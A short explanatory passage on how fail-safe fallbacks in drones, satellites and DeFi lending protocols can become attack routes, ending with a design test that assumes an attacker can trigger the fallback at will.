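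The fallback can make a drone or satellite easier to attack. *Cyber-Physical Attacks on UAS Networks* (2017) describes how an adversary could jam the radio link of a drone that hovers when it loses contact, which would make the drone easier to capture or destroy. Satellites have a safe mode designed to restore contact rather than to keep intruders out. *Toward Secure Operation and Management (O&M) of Satellite Constellations* (2026) warns that some satellites accept an unprotected command to enter this mode, so anyone who learns the command can use it. Removing the command would close this route but could lock out the operators, who can't repair a satellite in orbit. Switching to safe mode automatically after a period without valid commands avoids the need for a secret command, but an attacker might trigger the switch by jamming the link long enough.

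Designers can test a fallback by assuming an attacker can trigger it at will and asking what they would gain. Venus and Blizz would have failed this test, because valuing Luna at its last known price let anyone borrow against it when it was nearly worthless. If they had refused new loans against Luna whenever the price feed stopped, an attacker who interrupted the feed could only have blocked those loans.
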